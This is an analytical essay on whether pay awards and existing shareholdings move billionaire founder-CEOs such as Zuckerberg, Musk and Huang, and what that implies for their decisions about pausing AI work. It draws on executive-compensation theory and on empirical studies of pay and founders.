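# Whether pay incentives move billionaire founder-CEOs, and what that means for pausing AI work

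## The question, the three founders and what their companies pay them

Large American companies pay their chief executives mainly in stock. Shareholders cannot follow every decision an executive makes, so the board of directors, which they elect to oversee management, ties the executive's wealth to the share price. Many boards hand over the stock only once the company reaches a certain market value (the total price of all its shares), profit or number of products sold.

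Pay incentives suit a manager whose fortune depends on the job. It is much less clear that they suit a founder-CEO, meaning a chief executive who founded the company, or whom the company treats as a founder, and who holds a large block of its shares. Three founder-CEOs run companies at the centre of AI: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at Tesla and SpaceX, and Jensen Huang at the chipmaker Nvidia. Each owns stock worth more than $100 billion, so a normal pay package adds very little to his wealth. All three may have to decide whether to pause AI work for safety reasons, at some cost to their shareholders and themselves. If pay can influence them, boards could use it to make that decision easier or harder. Otherwise, anyone who wants a pause will need another way to bring it about.

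One view is that more pay stopped mattering to these men long ago, because another billion dollars would probably buy them little they can't already afford. Zuckerberg asked Meta's board to fix his salary at $1 a year, and he receives no bonus or stock, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that sets out a company's pay and other matters before its annual shareholder vote. Musk never accepted the minimum-wage salary that Tesla used to record for him, and Tesla ended it in 2019 at his request.

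The opposite view, that Musk does want the money, starts from the bargaining over his pay. In 2025 a committee of Tesla's directors concluded that the company lacked an incentive for Musk's future work, and designed an award worth up to $1 trillion. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, defended it in interviews with three newspapers on a single day, and Tesla (2025) filed copies with the securities regulator as campaign material for the shareholder vote. Four months later SpaceX's board granted Musk another very large award. Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who served as an expert witness for Tesla in the litigation over Musk's 2018 award, told Reuters in November 2026 that Musk was unlikely to want an easy payday: "He doesn't want a couple cookies. He wants the whole bag." Musk's own public requests have been for voting power, so his bargaining is only weak evidence that he wants the money.

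### Stakes, awards and votes

A founder's *stake* is the shares he already owns. An *award* is new shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that the board grants, usually on conditions. Boards often divide a large award into *tranches*, and the executive earns each one when the company reaches its target, or *milestone*. *Vesting* is when the shares become the executive's own. It can come years after he meets the target, because boards also use awards to keep people from leaving.

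A share normally carries both a claim on the company's value (its *economic rights*) and a vote at shareholder meetings (its *voting rights*). Some companies have a *dual-class* structure, in which one class of shares has more votes than another, so a founder can control the company while owning a minority of it. Meta's Class A shares, which anyone can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. SpaceX sets the same ratio and also lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares.

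What matters for a decision about pausing is the *marginal incentive*, which is how much a person gains or loses from that particular decision, rather than his total wealth or pay. Zuckerberg's salary is $1, but a decision that lowered Meta's share price by 1% would reduce the value of his stake by about $2.5 billion. The $1 salary means only that the board has added nothing to the incentive he already had, not that he has little money at stake in what Meta does next.

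### What each founder owns and receives

Zuckerberg owns roughly 14% of Meta and holds about 61% of the voting power, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that presses companies on governance. The data service Boardroom Alpha puts Meta's market value at about $1.8 trillion, which makes his stake worth around $250 billion.

Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an April 2026 amendment to its annual report, lists Musk with 20.3% of the shares. That counts 413 million shares in his trust and 304 million that he can buy at $23.34 each under the 2018 award. At Tesla's closing price for 2025, $449.72, the trust's shares were worth $186 billion and the options about $130 billion after subtracting the purchase price. Without the options he would own a little under 13%. Under an April 2026 agreement, the option shares vest only if he stays in a senior role until January 2028, so part of his apparent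 fortune still depends on his staying.

Reuters reports that Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX. Fortune (2026) valued that stake, roughly 5 billion shares, at about $825 billion in June 2026.

| Founder and company | Share owned | Share of votes | Approximate value of stake | Latest annual pay | Award outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, Meta | About 14% | About 61% | $250 billion | $1 salary for 2025, no bonus or stock; security costs are extra | None |
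| Musk, Tesla | 20.3%, with the 2018 options | 20.3%, once he exercises those options | $315 billion | $158.4 billion reported for 2025, nothing realised | 423.7 million shares; market values from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, plus operational milestones |
| Musk, SpaceX | Nearly half | About 85% | $825 billion | Larger award dates from January 2026 | More than 1.3 billion shares; market values up to $7.5 trillion, plus a Mars colony or data centres in space |
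| Huang, Nvidia | Between 3% and 4% | The same; one class of shares | Over $100 billion | About $50 million (fiscal year to January 2025) | Regular stock grants with profit and share-return targets |

Huang's annual pay of $50 million is less than 0.05% of his stake, though his figures are rounded and a year older than the others. The first view, that pay is too small to matter, fits him much better than it fits the Tesla award. If that award paid out in full, it would be worth roughly three times what Musk owned in Tesla at the end of 2025. Tesla's directors responded to Musk's existing wealth by making the award very large, so it can't be dismissed as too small. How likely he is to earn it, and how much any one decision changes that likelihood, are harder to determine.

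### Why Tesla reported $158 billion and Musk received nothing

American securities rules require a company to report the estimated value of a stock award in the year it grants the award, even if the executive may never collect it. Tesla granted Musk two awards in 2025. It valued the main one, the 2025 CEO Performance Award, at a maximum of $132.3 billion, which assumes he meets every performance condition. It valued the other, an interim award of 96 million shares, at $26.1 billion. The two total $158.4 billion.

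Musk had no salary, and neither grant gave him anything he could sell. He had earned no tranche of the performance award. The interim award was meant to keep him at Tesla while the courts decided whether he could use his 2018 options, and under its terms he would lose it if he won. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the options in December 2025, and he forfeited the interim award in April 2026.

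Tesla therefore published two ratios of Musk's pay to that of its median employee, who received $62,786. The ratio was 2,522,203 to 1 using his reported pay and 0.00 to 1 using his realised pay. Neither ratio is much use for judging incentives. The first relies on an accounting estimate, made on the day of the grant, of pay he may never receive, and the second leaves out how much he had to gain from future success. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk's Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* added that Tesla's shares had fallen 15% in 2026 by the time of the filing, which put the first target further off.

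### The 2025 Tesla award

Tesla's board granted the award on 3 September 2025 and shareholders approved it on 6 November. It consists of 423,743,904 shares in 12 equal tranches of about 35.3 million. Musk has to pass two tests to earn each tranche.

The first test is Tesla's market value, which must average at least the target over both six months and 30 days. The targets start at $2 trillion and rise by $500 billion with each tranche, reaching $6.5 trillion for the tenth. The last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion.

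The second test is operational, and it is cumulative: one milestone out of a list of 12 for the first tranche, any two for the second, and so on until the twelfth requires them all. Four of the milestones concern products:

- 20 million Tesla vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to FSD, Tesla's driving software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

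The remaining eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and several other items. The first five are $50 billion, $80 billion, $130 billion, $210 billion and $300 billion. The last three are each $400 billion, which Tesla must reach in three separate twelve-month periods. For the last two tranches, Musk must also develop a plan for his succession and the board must approve it.

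The award leaves some room for a pause in AI work, because any milestones count until the final tranche. On paper, Musk could earn nine of the 12 tranches from vehicle deliveries and profit, even if Tesla never met its targets for driving subscriptions, robots or robotaxis. But the market-value test would probably stop him long before that, because it is hard to imagine investors valuing Tesla at $6 trillion as a carmaker. The pressure to continue AI work therefore comes more from the share price than from the robot and robotaxi targets.

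Musk has ten years from the grant to meet the targets, so a delay of a few months would not by itself make him forfeit anything. Shares he earns in the first five years vest after seven and a half, in March 2033, and any he earns later vest in September 2035. He must remain chief executive, or an executive in charge of product development or operations, until they vest. He can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, years before he can claim their value.

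The award is also worth less than its share count implies. Tesla will subtract $334.09 from the value of each vested share, or Musk can pay that sum in cash, so he profits only from growth since September 2025. Reuters estimated that the first tranche would bring him $20 billion of stock at a Tesla market value of $2 trillion. Subtracting $11.8 billion leaves about $8 billion. The subtractions for all 12 tranches total about $142 billion.

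By early November 2026 Tesla's market value was about $1.6 trillion, and Reuters reported that Musk had met none of the targets. Committees of the Tesla and SpaceX boards were then considering a merger, which would change the terms. If another company acquires Tesla, the operational milestones no longer apply, and Musk would earn every tranche whose market-value target Tesla meets at the time of the deal. He would lose the rest, which at $1.6 trillion would be all of them.

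### The SpaceX awards

SpaceX has granted Musk two awards. The larger, from January 2026, consists of 1 billion restricted Class B shares in 15 equal tranches, according to listing documents reported in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Each tranche has its own market-value target, up to $7.5 trillion, and also requires a permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants. Fortune (2026) described the shares as vesting only at $7.5 trillion, but that target applies only to the final tranche.

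The smaller award comes from xAI, Musk's AI company. SpaceX took over xAI's pay plan for him when it bought the company. The award is tied to another set of market values and to data centres in space capable of "delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year", in the wording Reuters quotes. Musk has said this would require making satellites on the moon.

Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) puts their combined value at $760 billion if SpaceX reaches the highest market value in each award. Equilar, an executive-pay research firm, later calculated $719 billion for Reuters using the number of SpaceX shares then outstanding. Musk can already vote all the shares in the awards, though he has met neither the Mars condition nor the data-centre one.

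These awards look like weak incentives for a decision in the next few years. Musk could triple SpaceX's value, settle 500,000 people on Mars and still collect nothing from the larger award. Its targets are so unlikely to be met that a six-month delay to an AI model would make almost no difference. The data-centre award rewards building more computing power for AI, so on its face it discourages a pause, but its target is nearly as remote. Matthew Bloomfield, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, called the SpaceX plan "just a marketing document". Four of the compensation experts Reuters consulted thought the board could probably amend the plan however it liked. If they are right, the written targets matter less than what Musk and his directors would agree to if a target became inconvenient.

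### What a pause would mean at each company

A pause is a company's decision, for safety reasons, to stop or delay training, releasing or deploying an AI system, or supplying hardware for one. The three founders would give up quite different things by pausing.

Meta trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. When it reported its results for the first quarter of 2026, the company announced the first model from its Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg said that it was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026). Pausing would mean halting a training run or keeping a finished model out of Meta's apps. Meta's revenue that quarter was $56.3 billion, a third more than a year earlier, and it came overwhelmingly from advertising. Most of that revenue would continue through a pause on new models, but the share price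 would fall to the extent that investors are paying for AI products Meta has yet to sell.

Tesla builds driving software, robotaxis and humanoid robots. It could pause by withholding a new version of the software, keeping robotaxis off the road or stopping robot deliveries. Musk's frontier models belong to xAI, which became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026. Fortune reported that the deal valued the rocket business at $1 trillion and the AI business at $250 billion, or a fifth of the merged company. SpaceX would therefore decide whether to stop training those models, and no milestone in the Tesla award refers to them. Tesla has some money at stake in xAI's progress. It completed an investment of about $2 billion in SpaceX in March 2026, and in 2025 it earned $430 million from xAI, mostly by selling it large batteries. These are small sums for a company worth $1.6 trillion.

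Nvidia mainly supplies the chips that other companies use to train and run their models. Huang could pause by refusing or delaying shipments when he judged the customer or the use unsafe. Chips are Nvidia's main business, so its sales would fall almost at once, whereas Meta could hold back a model and keep selling advertisements. The safety benefit would also depend on what other companies did, because a customer could keep using the chips it already had or buy from a competitor.

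## How pay is meant to change a decision, and what great wealth does to it

Suppose Meta's share price falls after Zuckerberg holds back a new model. Shareholders can see the price, but they can't easily tell whether he made a sound decision about safety, made a poor one, or had bad luck with the timing. Economists study this difficulty with the *principal-agent model*. The principal is the board, acting for the shareholders, and the agent is the chief executive it hires. Edmans and Gabaix (2015), in *Executive Compensation*, a survey of the theory, set out the standard version, which runs in this order:

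1. The board offers a contract stating how the executive's pay will depend on the company's value.
2. The executive accepts it or takes another job.
3. He chooses an action that raises the company's expected value but costs him something personally.
4. Luck pushes the value up or down.
5. Everyone sees the final value, and the board pays him what the contract promised.

The board sees only the final value, which depends on both the executive's action and luck, so it ties his pay to that value. If it could see the action, it would tell him what to do and pay him a flat salary. Economists call the action "effort", but the term covers judgment as well as hard work. Choosing a profitable project over a pet project counts as effort, and so does turning down a bad acquisition.

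### The two conditions a contract has to meet

The executive has to want the job, and once he has it he has to prefer the action the board wants. Economists call these the *participation* condition and the *incentive* condition:

- Participation: expected pay − personal cost of the wanted action ≥ value of his best alternative job
- Incentive: expected pay − personal cost, if he takes the wanted action ≥ expected pay − personal cost, if he does anything else

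Suppose a reorganisation would raise a company's value by $1 billion, but the chief executive would find the stress and lost leisure as bad as losing $2 million. Even a very high salary gives him no reason to reorganise, because he receives it either way. If the board also promises him 0.3% of any increase in value, he gains $3 million from reorganising, which leaves him $1 million better off overall, so he goes ahead. The smallest share that would persuade him is 0.2%. If he could get a job worth $10 million elsewhere, the board must also pay him a salary of at least $9 million to keep him.

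A larger share would make an executive care more about the company's value. In the simplest version of the model, the board's best contract sells him the whole company, so he bears every gain and loss. Most executives can't afford that, and most would want extra pay for carrying so much risk. Musk owns nearly half of SpaceX, so he is already much closer to that arrangement than a hired manager could be.

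The participation condition also works differently for founders. A founder who resigns keeps the shares he owns outright, so losing his job doesn't threaten his fortune the way it threatens a hired manager's. Boards can make leaving more expensive by delaying vesting, as Tesla's did with Musk's 2018 option shares. The delay gives him a very strong reason to stay until January 2028 but has little effect on what he does while he is there. He could stop every AI project at Tesla and still collect the shares, as long as the board kept him on.

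The "wanted action" in the model is whatever raises the company's value. Harm to others matters only if it lowers that value, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. If a pause would cost shareholders money and mostly benefit the public, a contract that works perfectly for shareholders would make the pause less likely.

### Dollars gained for every $1,000

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, measured how closely American chief executives' wealth followed that of their shareholders. They counted pay, options, shareholdings and the risk of dismissal, and estimated that an executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. A decision that destroyed $1 billion of shareholder value would therefore cost the executive about $3.25 million.

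Executives' shares accounted for much more of this link than their pay or the risk of dismissal did. But most executives owned a trivial fraction of their company, and their ownership had declined over the previous fifty years. Jensen and Murphy suspected that political pressure had stopped boards from rewarding performance more strongly. In *CEO Incentives*, a version for business readers, Jensen and Murphy (1990) added that chief executives' pay varied no more than that of hourly and salaried employees.

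By Jensen and Murphy's measure, a founder who owns 1% of a company gains $10 for every $1,000 added to shareholder value. Zuckerberg gains about $140 at Meta. Musk gains about $200 at Tesla, counting his 2018 options, and nearly $500 at SpaceX. Huang has the smallest share of the three and gains $30 to $40, which is roughly ten times the 1990 estimate. Jensen and Murphy's complaint about weak incentives doesn't apply to these men.

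The dollars-per-$1,000 figure doesn't measure how much a founder cares about each dollar, though. Zuckerberg gains far more than an ordinary chief executive when his company does well, but he needs the money far less.

### What another billion is worth at $200 billion

Economists use a *utility function* to convert a person's wealth into a measure of satisfaction. A common choice is the logarithm, under which a 1% rise in wealth adds the same satisfaction however rich the person is. For someone with $200 billion, $1 billion is a gain of 0.5%, so by this measure it is worth as much to him as $500 is to someone with $100,000.

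The logarithm belongs to a family of functions with *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(W) = W^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ln(W) when γ = 1

Here W is wealth, and γ (gamma) sets how sharply the curve flattens as wealth grows. One more dollar adds 1 ÷ W^γ of satisfaction, so when wealth doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 and by three-quarters if γ is 2. The name refers to risk because people with a curved utility function avoid even bets, since losing a sum would reduce their satisfaction more than winning it would increase it.

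Studies of executive pay often set γ at 2 or 3. When it is 2, the formula becomes u(W) = −1 ÷ W, and the comparison works out as follows:

- Going from $200 billion to $201 billion adds 1/200,000,000,000 − 1/201,000,000,000, or about 0.000000000000025.
- One dollar adds 1/100,000², or 0.0000000001, for the person with $100,000.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives $0.00025, or one-fortieth of a cent.

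The result depends enormously on γ:

| Curvature (γ) | Gain to someone with $100,000 that equals $1 billion to someone with $200 billion |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts the same) | $1 billion |
| 0.5 | $1.95 million |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $500 |
| 1.5 | 35 cents |
| 2 | One-fortieth of a cent |
| 3 | About one eight-billionth of a dollar |

The richer person has 2 million times as much money, and the formula raises that ratio to the power of γ, so each increase of 1 in γ divides the answer by 2 million. A value of γ that gives sensible answers about a manager with $5 million may give absurd ones about Zuckerberg, because the formula assumes the same curvature at every level of wealth. The formula can't show whether founders care about another billion, since the choice of γ largely determines the answer.

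The founders' portfolios give some reason to doubt the higher values of γ. Someone with a γ of 2 should be very unwilling to keep nearly all his wealth in one company. If its shares had an annual volatility of 40%, then by a standard approximation the risk would be as bad for him as losing about 16% of his wealth each year. Founders who keep concentrated stakes may mind risk much less than a γ of 2 implies. But they may accept the risk because the shares give them control, so their holdings are only weak evidence about γ.

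Whatever the right value of γ is, it applies to losses as well as gains. If a pause cut Meta's share price by 10%, Zuckerberg's stake would lose about $25 billion. With logarithmic utility, that would feel like losing $10,000 out of $100,000, which most people would work hard to avoid. With a γ of 2, it would feel like losing less than half a cent out of $100,000. So if money has lost so much of its value to him that a $1 billion bonus means nothing, the $25 billion loss would mean very little too.

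### When the personal cost rises with wealth

A founder's decision depends on how he weighs money against other things he wants, such as leisure, reputation or a clear conscience. The calculation so far leaves these out because it compares his money only with someone else's. If they satisfy him as much as ever while extra money matters less to him as he gets richer, they will eventually outweigh any sum a board could offer.

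Edmans, Gabaix and Landier (2009), in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium*, reject that assumption. In their model an executive's utility is his pay multiplied by a factor that depends on effort, so working harder is like losing a percentage of what he has. They argue that a richer executive will spend more on leisure and private projects, just as he spends more on everything else. A free day is also worth more to him, because he has more money to enjoy it with. Macroeconomists make the same multiplicative assumption because wages have risen greatly since the Second World War without people working much more, which is hard to explain if the value of leisure stays fixed.

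A simplified version shows what follows for a founder. Let *s* be the fraction of his wealth that he holds in the company, and *d* the percentage by which a decision would lower its value. Let *k* be what he would gain personally from the decision, as a percentage of his wealth. He will avoid the decision if

s × d > k

The financial incentive against pausing depends on the percentage change in a CEO's wealth for each 1% change in the company's value, not on his total wealth. If all of Zuckerberg's wealth were in Meta and a pause would lower Meta's value by 5%, he would pause only if doing so was worth more than 5% of his wealth to him. An executive with $100,000, all of it in company shares, would face the same choice with $5,000 to lose. A founder's stake keeps his wealth closely tied to the company's value however rich he becomes.

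Edmans and colleagues show that the result holds for any utility function in which money and the effort factor enter as a product, whatever the curvature γ. The argument therefore depends more on how personal burdens, measured in dollars, grow with wealth than on the size of γ. If a founder would give up 5% of his fortune for a clear conscience at every level of wealth, his pay and stake still influence him as he gets richer. If he would give up only a fixed dollar amount, even a small fall in the share price could outweigh his conscience once he is rich enough.

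Musk's case is more complicated because he has two very large stakes. Tesla makes up about 28% of their combined value and SpaceX the rest. This calculation excludes his other assets and uses valuations from different dates.

| Founder and company | Gain per $1,000 of shareholder value | Change in stake for a 1% change in share price | Percentage change in wealth for a 1% change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
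| Zuckerberg, Meta | $140 | $2.5 billion | Up to 1% |
| Musk, Tesla | $200 | $3.2 billion | About 0.28% |
| Musk, SpaceX | Nearly $500 | $8.3 billion | About 0.72% |
| Huang, Nvidia | $30 to $40 | Over $1 billion | Up to 1% |

In the last column, Huang is level with Zuckerberg and well above Musk at Tesla, which reverses the order by dollars per $1,000. Huang owns a small share of Nvidia, but if that share is nearly all he has, a fall in Nvidia's price cuts his wealth by nearly the same percentage. The figures for Zuckerberg and Huang are upper limits, since both may own other assets. Pausing xAI's models would cost Musk money through SpaceX, the larger of his two stakes.

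Edmans and colleagues use the model to argue, in reply to Jensen and Murphy, that $3.25 per $1,000 may be enough, because a good strategic decision adds so much value to a large company that even a tiny share gives the executive a large gain. The model predicts that when one company is ten times the size of another, its chief executive's fractional stake should be about a fifth as large, which is close to the figure of about a quarter in the data. They also calculated that existing incentives would deter a harmful decision unless its private benefit to the executive exceeded 0.9 times his annual pay.

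That close match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the incentives caused executives to act differently. Boards choose contracts to suit the company and the person, so executives with different contracts differ in other ways too. In *Executive Compensation*, a survey of theory and evidence, Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017) found almost no natural experiments in which contracts varied as if by chance. The 2009 paper also lacked data on what executives owned outside their companies, so it divided the change in wealth by annual pay rather than by total wealth. For Zuckerberg, that would mean dividing $2.5 billion by $1. The principle can still apply to founders, but nobody designed or tested that measure with people like him in mind.

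Even in theory, pay can affect only some decisions. An executive can apply a new strategy across the whole company, so its effect grows with the company's size. A private jet costs the same whatever the company is worth, so at a large company it lowers the share price too little to deter anyone. Boards have to control that sort of spending by monitoring it directly.

A long pause at Meta or Nvidia would count as a strategic decision, and the founder's stake would strongly influence it. Many smaller safety decisions would be more like the jet. If an extra month of testing lowered Meta's value by $100 million, Zuckerberg would lose about $14 million, or less than 0.006% of his stake. Neither his stake nor an ordinary award would give him much financial reason to skip the extra testing.

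### Starting from wealth rather than this year's pay

*Is CEO pay too high and are incentives too low?* (Core and Guay, 2010) proposes a framework for executive contracts based on wealth. Under such an approach, a board considers what the executive already owns and how much of it depends on the company before deciding whether to add anything. Two executives can receive the same grant and have very different incentives if one has most of his money in the company and the other has most of it elsewhere.

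Zuckerberg's $1 salary looks sensible, since a normal grant would hardly change the incentives his stake already gives him. Tesla's directors concluded in 2025 that the company lacked an incentive for Musk's future work, but that conclusion is harder to defend. If they meant that he had no financial reason to improve Tesla, they overlooked his shares. A better argument for an award is that Musk's other businesses compete for his attention. Most of his fortune is in SpaceX, so an hour spent there may earn him more than an hour spent at Tesla, and a large enough award could narrow the gap.

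### Three different claims about founders and money

People who doubt that pay influences founders often run together three claims that have quite different consequences for a pause.

One possibility is that money doesn't move founders at all. For this to be true, money must quickly lose its value to a founder as his wealth grows, while the other things he wants keep theirs. If so, offering him a bonus to pause would be useless. But he would also have little financial reason to refuse, since a fall in the share price would mean almost nothing to him. His decision would depend on what he believed about the risks and what else he wanted.

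Another is that founders do respond to money, but new awards add little to the incentive their existing stake already gives them. If Tesla's market value rose from $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion, Musk's existing shares and options would gain about $81 billion, while the first tranche of his 2025 Tesla award would add only about $8 billion.

The claim that his existing stake dominates is weaker at the top of the award. At a valuation of $8.5 trillion, his existing holdings would have gained about $1.4 trillion and the full award would be worth about $880 billion, far too much to dismiss as a small addition. If the stake does dominate, a founder considering a costly pause already stands to lose a lot of money. A board could in principle offset that loss, but the payment would have to be large compared with the loss he expects, and a normal bonus would be far too small.

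The remaining claim is that new awards influence founders as recognition rather than as money to spend. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2024) model this in *A Theory of Fair CEO Pay*. Their executive believes he deserves a certain share of what the company produces. If the board pays him less, he loses additional satisfaction in proportion to the shortfall. Suppose he thinks 1% is fair and the company produces $1 billion, so he expects $10 million. If the board pays him $4 million and each dollar of shortfall bothers him twice as much as a dollar of pay pleases him, the $6 million shortfall cancels the satisfaction from $12 million of pay. He ends up with the equivalent of minus $8 million, which is worse for him than receiving no pay from a company that produced nothing.

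In the model, the board often does better to pay such a person nothing below a certain level of output and his fair share above it than to always pay him his fair share, because he will work hard to avoid the insult of receiving nothing. This arrangement resembles a performance award such as Musk's at Tesla. Chaigneau and colleagues also found that a board may link pay to results even when the executive needs no encouragement to work. Without that link, he would find the job unfair and turn it down.

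The theory could explain why a man with hundreds of billions of dollars would bargain over more. Under it, the pay he considers fair grows with the company, so at Tesla's size it could be tens of billions, whether or not he has any use for the money. This is still a theory, and it assumes the sense of fairness. *CEO compensation* (Edmans, Gosling and Jenter, 2023) offers some support, reporting that directors and investors said chief executives value extra pay mainly as recognition, although few of the executives they had in mind can have been founders with $100 billion.

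If recognition is a founder's main motive, encouraging a pause could cost much less than the size of his stake suggests. The board would have to make sure that acting responsibly didn't make him miss a milestone and the public credit that goes with it, but it wouldn't have to make up his whole loss. This would work better on Musk, who has sought very large pay awards, than on Zuckerberg, who has no pay award that Meta's board could use to honour him.

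Founders' behavior can help separate the claims. A founder who is indifferent to money should care little about either his share price or his next grant. One who is moved by his existing stake should defend the share price but spend little effort bargaining over a grant that is small compared with that stake. One who wants recognition may fight for a grant he doesn't need and care a good deal about who approves it. Musk's bargaining with Tesla fits recognition better than indifference, though it also fits a desire for voting power.

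## What studies find about chief executives who are founders or already rich

Researchers can rarely see what a chief executive owns outside the company, and boards almost never vary pay at random. The evidence on rich executives and founders therefore comes from indirect sources, such as surveys of the directors who set pay, Swedish tax records and billionaires' changes of address. None of it concerns a decision like pausing AI work, but it helps show whether money still influences rich people and what kinds of decisions it affects.

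### What directors think motivates a chief executive

In late 2020 Edmans and colleagues wrote to 1,312 non-executive directors (board members who don't manage the company) at firms in London's FTSE All-Share index, and to 556 professional investors in British shares. They received anonymous replies from 203 directors and 159 investors, or 15.5% and 28.6% of those they contacted, and then interviewed 14 of them. One question asked what motivates a chief executive to perform strongly. These are the shares who rated each motive as important or very important:

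| Motive | Directors | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation (wanting to do the job well for its own sake) | 92% | 91% |
| Personal reputation | 91% | 96% |
| Bonuses, shares and future pay rises | 76% | 68% |
| Competition within the industry | 62% | 67% |
| The level of pay | 55% | 37% |
| The chance of moving to a bigger company | 18% | 46% |
| The risk of being fired | 11% | 25% |

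Directors ranked financial incentives third, but three-quarters still thought they mattered. Directors ranked the risk of dismissal last, and it should matter even less to Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes.

Most of the directors (77%) said that outside pressure, mainly from investors, had at some point made them offer a chief executive less pay than they wanted to. Of these, 42% said the chief executive was less motivated as a result, 41% said the lower offer did no harm, and only 7% said the executive left. The 41% figure is fairly convincing, because directors who say a lower offer did no harm imply that they had been willing to overpay. The 42% figure is weaker evidence, since directors who approve high pay would like to think it achieves something.

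In the standard model, a smaller pay package can make an executive leave, but it doesn't change how hard he works. The directors attributed the loss of motivation to a sense of fairness, which Chaigneau and colleagues also assume in their model. When setting a new chief executive's pay, the directors gave more weight to pay at similar companies than to the other jobs that person could get. One director called it an issue of pride: "why does he earn more than me?" Zuckerberg doesn't easily fit this explanation, because he asked for $1 while other chief executives were receiving tens of millions.

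About three-quarters of both groups also thought good recent performance justified a pay rise, even though the executive's shares would usually have gained value already. Interviewees said a pay rise means more as recognition than a gain in share value, because the board has to decide on it and the company has to publish it. Edmans and colleagues give the example of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle. He owned more than $100 billion of its stock and received over $1 billion a year in dividends, yet in a typical year he also got a cash bonus of several million dollars. Ellison is as rich as the founders in question here, but his bonus shows only that Oracle's board thought it worth paying, not that it changed what he did.

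Intrinsic motivation may not favour caution. Some respondents warned that it can lead executives to expand for the sake of size, fund research out of scientific curiosity, or build the best possible product when a cheaper one would earn more. A founder who cares about AI for its own sake could continue with a model that loses money as easily as pause a profitable one.

The survey's biggest limitation is that it covers what directors and investors believe about chief executives, not what chief executives think. The respondents were also describing British managers, mostly hired ones, during the pandemic. Median pay for chief executives in the FTSE 100, the largest British companies, was £3.6 million in 2021. A founder with $250 billion presumably has even less need of extra pay for living expenses than these executives do, but it is harder to say whether he wants recognition as much.

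### Comparing the stake with everything else the executive owns

According to the theory of incentives measured against wealth, an executive responds to the percentage of his wealth that depends on the company. To test this, researchers need to know his total wealth, which American companies don't disclose. Swedish tax and share-ownership records made such a test possible.

In *CEO Personal Wealth, Equity Incentives and Firm Performance*, Elsilä, Kallunki and colleagues (2009) combined those records for 355 chief executives at 301 listed Swedish companies between 1999 and 2005. They had data on the executives' shares in their own company and in others, as well as their property, bank deposits, funds and debts. The median executive owned only 0.2% of their company, but on average, the executives' shares in it made up 53% of their total assets, before subtracting debts. Elsilä and colleagues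 call this percentage the wealth ratio.

They then tested whether the wealth ratio predicted the company's operating profit the following year, as a percentage of its assets, after allowing for sales, debt, industry, the year, and whether the executive had been buying or selling shares. The predicted return on assets was 7.2 percentage points higher for a company whose executive had all their wealth in it than for one whose executive had none in it. A more typical difference in the ratio, 37 percentage points, predicted a return about 2.6 points higher. That is large compared with the median return of 4.8%, but returns varied so much between companies that the ratio explained only a little of the variation.

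The fraction of the company an executive owned also predicted profit, but less reliably. When Elsilä and colleagues looked only at executives who owned less than 5% of their company, that fraction no longer had a significant effect, while the main versions of the wealth ratio still did. This supports judging Huang by the share of his fortune in Nvidia rather than by the 3% to 4% of Nvidia he owns.

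I would not be surprised if the true effect were smaller.

Before Elsilä's team adjusted for company size and the other factors, the wealth ratio was almost uncorrelated with the next year's profit (0.007), so the result depends heavily on those adjustments. Executives who expect good profits may also choose to keep more of their money in the company. Elsilä and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using the shares' accounting value as well as their market price, and got similar results, but the stakes were not randomly assigned.

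The largest stake in the sample was worth 10.2 billion kronor, or about $1.4 billion at the paper's exchange rate, but the median was only about $240,000. Zuckerberg's stake is nearly 180 times the largest and about a million times the median.

Older American studies, which measured only the fraction of the company owned, reached conflicting results. As Elsilä and colleagues recount, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) found that performance improved as insiders' ownership rose to 5%, worsened between 5% and 25%, and improved again above that. They attributed the decline to insiders having become hard to remove. Zuckerberg's 14% of Meta and Musk's 20% of Tesla both fall within that middle range. However, other studies found no significant relationship, and Zuckerberg has far more votes than a 14% stake would normally carry, so these thresholds are weak evidence about him.

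### Whether boards give richer executives stronger incentives

Becker (2006), in *Wealth and Executive Compensation*, found that richer chief executives in Sweden received stronger incentives. One explanation is that they can bear risk more easily. Losing $1 million would hurt someone with $2 million far more than someone with $50 million, so the richer person needs less extra pay to accept a risky contract.

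Another explanation is that rich executives are powerful enough to get the contracts they want. Becker tested this with executives' wealth from earlier years, usually before the company hired them, and the result held for one of his two measures of incentives. The result was also no stronger at companies where owners were likely to exercise little oversight, which counts against the power explanation. Richer executives didn't receive higher pay overall, so their wealth probably wasn't just a sign of greater ability.

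The link between executives' risk aversion and their incentives may not be very strong. Edmans and colleagues describe Becker's evidence as showing a weak relationship, and only 22% of the directors they surveyed said an executive's appetite for risk helped determine how much of his pay was variable.

Tesla's large awards to Musk fit Becker's pattern, but Meta's lack of any award to Zuckerberg doesn't. However, Becker's measure of wealth left out executives' shares in their own companies. A manager with $50 million in property and other companies' shares can take on the risk of holding his employer's stock. Zuckerberg's fortune is mostly in Meta, so he already bears a great deal of its risk, and Becker's reasoning doesn't clearly imply that Meta's board should add more. The study also examined how boards design contracts, not whether those contracts change executives' behavior.

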